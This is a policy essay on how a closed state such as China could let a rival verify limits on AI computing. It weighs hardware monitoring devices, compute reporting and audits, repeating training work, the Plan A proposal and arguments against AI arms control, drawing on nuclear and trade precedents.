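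On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites in person. The company gave no start date and has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

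The tool shows that companies can run location checks on a large scale, although 100,000 chips are a small fraction of the world's total. It is designed to detect smuggling, so it doesn't show a foreign government whether a training run exceeds a cap. A closed state might also notice that Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers about a year after calling it optional. After the state accepts a harmless monitoring feature, a software update or a change in American law could make it harmful.

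### Can both sides trust the same device?

The rival would have the opposite worry about chips made by the announcing state. If Huawei designed a chip and its security features, Washington might suspect that Beijing had told the company how to falsify the chip's reports.

American monitoring features will reach a shrinking share of China's chips unless Nvidia resumes sales there. Eastland reported that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

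To trust a Huawei chip, the rival would need its design files and a way to confirm that the finished chip matched them. Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved research problem. Huawei would also have to show its most advanced designs to a country whose export controls are meant to hold it back.

Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty, because neither government has to trust the company that made the AI chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same published design, keep it as simple as possible, and perhaps develop it together. The announcing state would watch the devices being made, scan them, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. It could also keep them off the internet, so that the rival couldn't easily extract data from them or send them commands. The rival would choose suppliers it trusted, put the devices in enclosures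 that reveal tampering, and regularly inspect some of them.

The computers that analyze the readings need similar protection. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that the rival supplies and operates in a room the state guards. Guards would search operators as they left and control the little information that went out. This would still put foreigners in a Chinese data center, but they would work in one room and not move around the laboratory or read its messages.

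Nuclear arms control has a precedent for jointly vetted equipment. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They demonstrated prototypes but never put the scheme into operation. Engineers from rival countries can evidently design such equipment together, but doing so can take years and doesn't guarantee an agreement to use it.

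Some monitoring devices would be easier to vet than others. A power sensor has few parts and measures something both sides understand. A FlexHEG processor, which reads a chip's memory and can cut its connections, has far more places where someone could hide an unwanted function. The devices the two governments could most easily trust would therefore also give the rival the least information.

### What a closed state would risk

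The most serious risk is that the rival could disable the chips. If it controlled the licenses, it could withhold them during a dispute over Taiwan, for example, and hospitals, banks and military units that depended on the chips would lose computing within days. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, but the state would have to trust the other countries not to side with its rival.

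Devices without an intentional off switch could also cause damage. If an enclosure is designed to destroy its chips when tampered with, a flaw could set it off by mistake, and an attacker who found the flaw might destroy thousands of chips at once. Technicians regularly open servers for repairs, so they would need a procedure that didn't look like tampering.

The expense depends on whether the state can keep its existing chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing China's 1.12 million declared H100-equivalents would cost about $34 billion, more than three times the $10.5 billion resale value of half of them. A government could therefore lose less money by scrapping half its chips than by replacing them all with ones its rival trusted.

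Retrofitting external devices should be much cheaper, but it would still be a large job. Precise monitoring might require a device on every chip, including China's 1.5 million H20s. Even one device per eight-chip server would mean nearly 190,000 devices for the H20s. Baker and colleagues say one sensor per rack would also be possible if the rival could accept larger errors.

Monitoring can also slow the chips down. In 2024, Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, and its coauthors measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language-model queries in the H100's confidential mode. This modest slowdown does not include any from recording and certifying every workload. Limits on the links between chips would slow work more for users who need thousands of chips to work closely together, such as scientists running large simulations.

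A state that accepted built-in monitoring would also need its rival's approval for future chips. In China's case, each new Huawei design would have to pass a foreign review, and the rival might delay approval for competitive reasons. China has spent years trying to free its chip industry from American decisions, and this requirement would make the industry partly dependent on them again.

If the agreement collapsed, the state could remove external sensors and taps and keep using its chips, although the rival would notice when the readings stopped. Chips that needed the rival's licenses would stop working unless the state could replace or unlock them. Licensing would therefore be a stronger commitment than sensors, but even an honest government would have a reason to refuse it.

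## Reporting compute under third-party checks

A government that refuses to put its rival's devices on its chips could still report how many chips it has and what it uses them for, and let an outsider check the figures. This is the least intrusive of the four measures, because the chips stay where they are and keep working, and the first report needs no new hardware. A dishonest state can file a report as easily as an honest one, so nearly all of the report's value depends on the checks.

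A report also changes what the rival has to prove. If the state has promised only to obey a training cap, discovering a building full of AI chips doesn't prove that it broke the cap, because the chips might be serving customers. Once the state has signed a list of its computing sites that it calls complete, leaving the building off that list is a breach, whatever the chips are running.

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and chemical analysis indicated several operations over a number of years. When the agency asked to see two undeclared waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments still didn't know how much plutonium North Korea had, but 13 years before its first nuclear test, they had good reason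 to think it was lying.

An error in a report is weaker evidence of cheating if an honest state could easily have made it. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of nearly 12,000 pages, and American officials treated its gaps as proof of hidden weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed most of its old chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and could not document the destruction. A state that has never counted its AI chips could also get its first report wrong in good faith, so an agreement might allow a few months for corrections.

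China, the European Union and the United States already require some AI companies to report on their systems. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

### What the report should contain

A useful report starts with an inventory of the chips at each site, including their models, serial numbers and locations. It then records every chip that the state's companies buy, make, move, sell or scrap, along with any they rent abroad. It also gives each site's electricity use and, for each large training run, the dates, the chips used and the total number of operations.

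Auditors can check these entries against one another. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips in January, acquires 400,000 during the year and scraps 50,000. It should have 1.35 million in December. If auditors count only 1.25 million, then 100,000 chips are missing, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month.

They can also compare the report with records that other people keep:

| Entry in the report | Outside evidence |
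|---|---|
| Chip numbers, models and locations | Manufacturers' sales records, and serial numbers on a sample of chips |
| Electricity use | Grid operators' accounts, and satellite images of cooling equipment |
| Large training runs | Saved copies of the model, which auditors can use to repeat part of the work |
| Purchases and transfers | Customs papers, sellers' accounts and factory output |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN brief, so its books would cover most of the world's supply. But Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so auditors would need SMIC's books too.

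An executive order of October 2023 required US companies to report similar figures, covering training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before filing its own report, a closed state could reasonably ask the United States to restore the requirement.

### Making the operations add up

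Compute accounting compares the work a site reports with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days.

If the reported jobs total 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1.4 × 10²⁵ are unexplained. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the gap could hide the training of such a model. A gap of this size every month would add up to the announcing state's cap of 10²⁶ operations in just over seven months.

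But the gap might exist only because the auditor's utilization figure is wrong. At this site, each percentage point of utilization equals about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations a month, so a four-point error can create or hide a gap larger than the European threshold.

| Actual utilization | Operations performed in 30 days | Unexplained if reported jobs total 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.91 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 × 10²⁵ |
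| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

If an auditor assumes 40 percent utilization, an honest operator whose chips averaged 35 percent would appear to be cheating, while a dishonest one whose chips averaged 45 percent could claim 40 and have to explain only half of the real gap. Errors of this size are quite likely. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent at different stages of training its largest Llama 3 model. The number format also matters, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

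Serving customers makes the calculation harder. A chip that is writing an answer one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it can be busy all day and still have a utilization of 10 percent or less. Suppose the operator says that 20,000 of its chips served customers all month at 10 percent utilization, when they were training a model at 40 percent. The report would account for every chip and every hour, but it would include only 0.5 × 10²⁵ of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations those chips performed.

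Auditors can narrow the range by running a declared job for an hour on the site's own machines and measuring its speed. They can also require the operator to assign every chip-hour, of which the example site has 72 million a month, to a job, a repair or idle time. But they would need readings from monitoring devices or a way to repeat some of the reported work to expose training that an operator has labeled as customer service.

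### Repeating samples of the work

An operator could also hide a secret training run by reporting a fake, permitted run that would have taken the same number of chip-hours. Auditors can test whether a reported run is real by repeating small parts of it.

During training, a company regularly saves snapshots of the model so that it can restart after a breakdown. Under this scheme, it would also send the auditors a fingerprint of each snapshot, and of the code and data used to get from one snapshot to the next. It would have to send these as the run progressed, before anyone knew which intervals between snapshots the auditors would check. The auditors would later pick some intervals at random and obtain the opening snapshot, code and data for each. They would check these against the fingerprints, rerun the interval on computers they trust, and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot.

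If the operator divides a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 equal intervals and fakes 5 percent of them, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake. Repeating those 60 takes 0.6 percent of the original computation, which 1,000 H100s could do in about 16 days. Storage is a bigger burden. A snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters takes roughly 14 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training, so 10,000 of them would fill 140 petabytes.

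The repeated work often won't match the original exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which thousands of chips add up their numbers. Auditors therefore have to accept small differences, which forgers can exploit, or make the company use slower settings that give identical results each time. Researchers proposed a check of this kind, called "proof-of-learning", in 2021, and the next year another team showed how to forge the proof with much less computation than the training took.

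A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one snapshot to the next, and how many operations the step requires. This is good evidence that the operator did not invent the job. It cannot detect unreported work or chips at undeclared sites.

Auditors could also rerun a sample of the model's answers to customers, if the operator kept the questions and recorded the random choices used to generate each answer. This would expose a training run disguised as serving customers, because the operator would have no genuine answers to show for those chip-hours. But it would also let the auditors read what customers had written.

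### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for declaring compute is *AI 2040*, better known by its subtitle, Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. Plan A is a story about the years to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

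Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an account by one of the plan's contributors, describes how the two governments would get control of the chips. They would order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the factories. They would trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which the planners estimate would locate 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centers, called whitesites, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's monitoring equipment.

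That equipment would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized an interview with Kokotajlo, the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would raise the cost of each new data center by up to 1 percent. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the other countries could verify what those companies were doing.

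Plan A proposes much more than a compute report. Under its proposal for "total research transparency," the public could see almost everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and experimental results. Customer data and the models' parameters would stay protected. A state that wanted to disclose as little as possible would probably start with one of the plan's smaller proposals, such as a rule that companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. At the site in the example, 20 percent is 14.4 million chip-hours a month. The unexplained work would take 9.5 million, so a company that had already used its full research allowance would exceed it by two-thirds.

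The plan is much vaguer about how to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, and "They bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing how such disputes would be settled. One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even this one would improve on the status quo.

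Compute accounting would regularly produce disputes, such as whether 1.4 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations are a breach or the result of a bad estimate of utilization. The two governments would need to agree beforehand how large a gap requires an explanation and who judges whether the explanation is good enough.

Plan A is supposed to work even if neither country trusts the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each country would still have to trust the opening declarations, the inspectors and the rules for classifying work. He notes that the plan's assessment lists the integrity of reporting among the tasks that are not started or behind schedule. In his view, China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military-linked work. He would begin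 with narrow obligations, such as notifications and limited access to declared civilian clusters. A compute report fits that approach better than it fits Plan A's grand bargain.

### Who should check the figures

The outside checker could be an international agency, a neutral state, a private auditor or a joint body. Each would depend in some way on whoever appoints and pays its staff and can send them home.

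An agency like the IAEA has the broadest backing. Its member states fund it, and the United States and China are the two largest contributors. Both sit on its board, which appoints the director general with the approval of all the members. But the inspected state can still reject inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones, which its agreement allowed. An agency that needed the UN Security Council's approval would be more fragile, because any of the five permanent members, including China, could end its work with a veto. Russia did this in March 2024 to the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, by vetoing its renewal.

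Neutral states played this role after the Korean War. Under the 1953 armistice, a commission checked that neither side brought reinforcements or additional weapons into Korea. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission could verify little in the North, and in 1956 the American-led UN Command ended its inspections in the South. After communist rule ended in Poland and Czechoslovakia, North Korea forced out their delegations. A neutral state would be hard to find for AI as well. Singapore has capable engineers, but under the American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, advanced chips going there generally need a license from Washington. Beijing might therefore doubt that Singapore would contradict the United States.

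A private auditor could probably hire experts more easily than a government could, but it might get little access. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the limits METR faced while preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss what they had learned. These companies had agreed to take part and work mostly in open states. In a closed state, the government could also deny the auditor visas or arrest its local staff.

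Brazil and Argentina both ran secret nuclear programs under military rule. In 1991, their elected governments set up a joint agency to keep accounts of each other's nuclear material. The two countries appoint equal numbers of commissioners, share the costs, and inspect each other's sites. A similar body for AI could deadlock whenever the two sides disagreed, and either country could leave. But it would be more likely than a neutral agency to persuade the rival, because the rival's own experts would see the evidence rather than have to rely on the agency's word.

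### What China accepted to keep its American listings

China has let Americans check sensitive records when refusing would have meant losing something valuable. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that traded on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million in sales. Beijing had long kept American inspectors away from the firms that audit Chinese companies, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the inspectors had no access to its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. More than 200 Chinese companies could have lost their American listings.

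In August 2022 the American and Chinese governments agreed to let inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board choose which audits to examine, see complete files and interview staff. The board is an American nonprofit whose members are appointed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, and China cannot dismiss any of its members. Chinese officials emphasized that the files would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. More than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

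In May 2023 the board reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. That November it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

Two weeks before the agreement was signed, however, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited cost and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that inspectors could not examine their auditors' future files. A state could similarly keep sensitive computing work from inspectors by moving it to sites that an agreement exempts.

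The American threat was effective partly because it never went away. The board reconsiders its access every year, and if China withdrew that access, the law would restart the countdown to a trading ban. A compute agreement could copy this by making some benefit, such as chip licenses, lapse unless auditors confirmed each year that they had seen what they needed. But audit files reveal much less about military power than computing records do, and China might value its secrecy about AI more than any such benefit.

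### Reports in exchange for chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both closed states, have accepted American conditions to get AI chips. Since 2023, the United States has required licenses to send advanced chips to either country, partly because it feared China would obtain or use them. G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, removed Huawei equipment from its systems to reassure Washington, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

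In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not say in its announcement what they had to report or how often, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the checks are.

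A supplier can enforce such terms by withholding the next shipment. The Gulf states had few other sources of advanced chips and were not giving up a program of their own. China makes many of its own chips and would have to report on those too, so offering it more American chips would probably secure less disclosure than it did from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

### A list of targets

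A state that declares its data centers shows a rival's military and intelligence services where its chips are. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, all of which Iran had declared to the IAEA. Israeli and American intelligence services knew these sites well, so the declarations may have made little difference. But Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within weeks, and any government deciding whether to declare its data centers will probably remember the bombing.

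Satellites already show where the largest data centers are. A detailed report would add the smaller sites and the types of chip at each one, which would help a rival decide where to aim a cyberattack or a missile. Plan A would deliberately create some of this vulnerability by putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Friedman warns that this could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis or during a false alarm.

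India and Pakistan have dealt with a similar risk by combining disclosure with a promise. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several military clashes. The promise would not stop a government that had decided on war, but it makes an attack on a listed site a clear breach.

A state could also reveal its list gradually. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way to do this for nuclear declarations, with North Korea in mind. The state would hand over its complete declaration in encrypted form, with a separate entry for each site, and unlock the entries one at a time as the agreement progressed. It could not change entries while they were locked. For AI, the state might publish its total number of chips at once, then unlock the entries for a few randomly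 chosen sites each month. The rival would wait longer for a full picture, but the state would not have to give it a complete target list on the first day.

Reporting its compute could be awkward for China. If a report confirmed that China has only about 1.1 million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips, American officials could conclude that their export controls were working and that China was giving up little by slowing down. A much higher total could alarm them and lead them to tighten the controls. Utilization figures might also show that Huawei's chips perform worse than their specifications suggest.

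Smuggled chips would be the hardest item for Beijing to report, because listing them would expose its dealers to American prosecutors, while omitting them would make the report false. Washington could offer an amnesty for past purchases in return for a complete list, but that would forgive the trade Congress is trying to stop.

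## The case that no such signal should be relied on

Some analysts think a rival should disregard all four measures, however much the announcing state gives up by taking them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published the essay in its journal and a nearly identical version in its Information Series.

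Dodge and Hochberg argue that governments cannot count AI the way they count weapons, and that China would gain by slowing the United States and would cheat. They want the United States to keep advanced chips and software from China and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. That advice would still apply even if Washington could check every Chinese promise, so better verification does not rebut it.

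### Counting chips and counting uses

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In their example, one model writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design a protein in the evening, while the inventory an inspector could examine stays the same. Countries compete over chip time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these suits inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

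*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports part of this case. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and researchers who study models' inner workings cannot yet offer evidence that their whole field would accept.

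But a training cap limits how developers make a model, regardless of how people later use it. An inspector enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ operations needs to know how much computing went into the model, and that computing requires physical chips and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want controls on hardware, on cloud access and even on "the chips already in the wild", which the United States could not enforce without finding and tracking chips. They cite a 2024 paper on computing power by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues as one source for how long American leverage might last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, cites the same paper for the view that computing power is a promising target for verification.

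Dodge and Hochberg reply that enforcement already has gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misrepresented where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. In those cases, though, American inspectors did not have the access to buyers that an agreement would give them. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is much stronger against limits on post-training and automated AI research, which inspectors cannot check by counting chips.

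### Why some technologies escape arms control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give a more general explanation of why AI would be hard to control. They point out that almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet rivals have limited some and failed to limit others. They explain the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same development path, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

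Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it depends on the technology's range of uses and its cost. When integration is high, inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement. The two variables help show which technologies make the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model most severe.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none (warships) |
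| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, some of which moved between categories as they developed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program, so the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

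Arms control for satellites became harder. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as an antisatellite weapon. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Of the five technologies Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone, only biological weapons became the subject of a treaty, and it had no verification system.

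They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military AI would look like civilian AI, and any evidence of its purpose would be hidden in the code. States would refuse to show the code because it could reveal how many other weapons and products work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the same point more strongly, calling civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable".

Vaynman and Volpe extrapolate their conclusion about AI from cases of weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They exclude components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity. They think most of the excluded technologies would also be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and no treaty limits them. But they acknowledge that governments would gain little from limiting such technologies, so the absence of treaties may reflect a lack of interest.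 Governments that seriously feared advanced AI would have more reason to try to limit it.

The best reply comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, making it similar to the technologies that states have managed to verify. This is only partly true of frontier AI in 2026. A very large training run differs from most commercial computing in its scale and network traffic, but the companies that train frontier models also sell them to the public, and they can use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers.

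The missile case suggests that a closed state could make its AI work easier to verify by confining large-scale training to a few data centers with no customers or military users, so that inspectors would see little else of value. But post-training and automated research could still happen at ordinary data centers, and the state would probably keep its military ones closed to inspectors.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behavior instead of capabilities. Governments could watch for the effects of forbidden acts without inspecting code, but they could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a secret AI program that gave its owner a decisive lead would leave the rival with no good response.

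### What a lagging state would gain

Dodge and Hochberg say China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. If everyone else slowed down while China tried to speed up, China would catch up. The Los Angeles Times describes a similar worry, that Beijing will say in negotiations that it is behind and obtain concessions. Its example is China's agreement to enter the World Trade Organization, which Washington later thought had put American companies at a disadvantage.

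Whether the lagging state gains depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's largest training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the lagging state's takes 10²⁶, and that without an agreement both would triple every year.

| Limit on the largest run | Leader after one year | Lagging state after one year | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Stays at five to one |
| Each side frozen at its present level | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Stays at five to one |
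| Common cap of 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Closes in about 18 months |
| Common cap of 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Closes at once |

Dodge and Hochberg's warning applies best to the shared cap of 5 × 10²⁶, under which the lagging state would give up nothing for a year and a half. The leading state could reasonably reject those terms. But the lagging state would catch up without breaking any promise, so its interest in the deal is not evidence that it plans to cheat.

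A state that gains more from an honest agreement also has more to lose by getting caught. In the earlier example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection exceeded one third. If being believed were worth 25 instead of 10, that threshold would fall to one quarter.

China's nuclear policy also shows that a state does not always seek limits when it is behind. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon says Beijing has shown "no appetite" for arms control talks. China says the countries with the largest arsenals should act first. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up.

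### The record of earlier treaties

Dodge and Hochberg write that Beijing "intends to cheat". They expect American law to make American companies obey an AI treaty and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese organizations do not. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements. They add that a country that obeys a treaty learns less about the weapons covered than a country that violates it. Similarly, a laboratory that kept to a training cap would not gain the experience with larger models that a cheating laboratory would.

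Their evidence about China comes mainly from trade, where they say China has accepted the benefits of agreements and avoided the obligations. They cite no Chinese document or statement showing a plan to cheat on AI. The trade record is a good reason to doubt an unsupported promise, but it does not establish what China would do under inspection.

The German example shows a failure of enforcement more than of detection. Dodge and Hochberg say that the other signatories knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. Germany was also a parliamentary republic until 1933, so it was not a closed state when the violations began. In December 1926, after a British newspaper reported the army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The government fell, but the cooperation continued.

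Exposing a breach therefore achieves little if nobody responds, which is a reason to make penalties take effect by default.

The Soviet record is evidence that a closed state may cheat systematically, and designers of verification systems already plan for that. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on forbidden AI work and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A treaty or a costly signal would not be enough without checks that could withstand that effort, and many of the devices needed for those checks are not ready.

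### Why China might distrust a request for transparency

A closed state has its own reasons to be skeptical. Its rival could use inspections to gather intelligence or choose targets, and an agreement might lock in the rival's lead. The rival might also accept the closed state's disclosures without slowing its own AI development.

Much of the direct evidence that Beijing thinks this way about AI comes from Americans, including Sullivan's remark that it treats proposed limits as a trap. Chinese officials speak in more general terms. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States within a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel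 for global AI governance. In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said the two countries should cooperate on AI as well as guard against its risks, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither man mentioned inspections, but their positions would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that opened Chinese data centers to inspectors while Washington kept restricting China's access to chips.

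Chinese experts have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. Li Bin of Tsinghua University has explained that ambiguity about the size of China's small arsenal helps protect it, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every weapon. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks if the United States came down to China's level. Beijing could make similar arguments about AI. The weaker side may have more need to keep its chips secret, and if both sides halved their computing capacity, the American advantage would remain.

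Some American writing gives Beijing reason to worry. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny AI capability to China "as broadly as possible" and to maintain "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail as a conflict intensifies. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. None of these people speaks for the US government, but a Chinese planner who had read them might question why Americans wanted a list of China's chips.

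The United States has also refused inspections in order to protect secrets. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban on antisatellite weapons could create an unacceptable risk, as Vaynman and Volpe recount. So a Chinese refusal would not prove that China was cheating. But the rival would still have no way to check until both sides trust monitoring devices that reveal less than inspections do.

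Doubts about reciprocity are harder to answer. American law does not stop a president from openly leaving an agreement, though Dodge and Hochberg may be right that it would discourage secret violations. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and, after accusing Russia of violations, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. If it left an AI agreement, China could not take back what American inspectors had learned. The two sides could limit this loss by exchanging disclosures of similar value at the same time and leaving the most sensitive until last, but China would still have to accept that a future president might withdraw.

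Some Chinese proposals avoid these problems by requiring much less access. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, recommends in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and explore promises not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks. Jiang also suggests exploring a ban on unmanned vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. China could follow all of these proposals while training ever larger models, so compliance would not show that it had slowed down. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control included its first chapter on emerging fields such as AI. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, thinks the document presents China more as a shaper of future rules than as a participant in traditional arms reductions.

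### Opposing a slowdown even if it can be verified

Dodge and Hochberg would oppose a slowdown even if engineers solved every verification problem, because they think American and Chinese goals are fundamentally at odds and that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. On their reasoning, if a perfect signal showed that China had stopped, the United States should use the pause to extend its lead.

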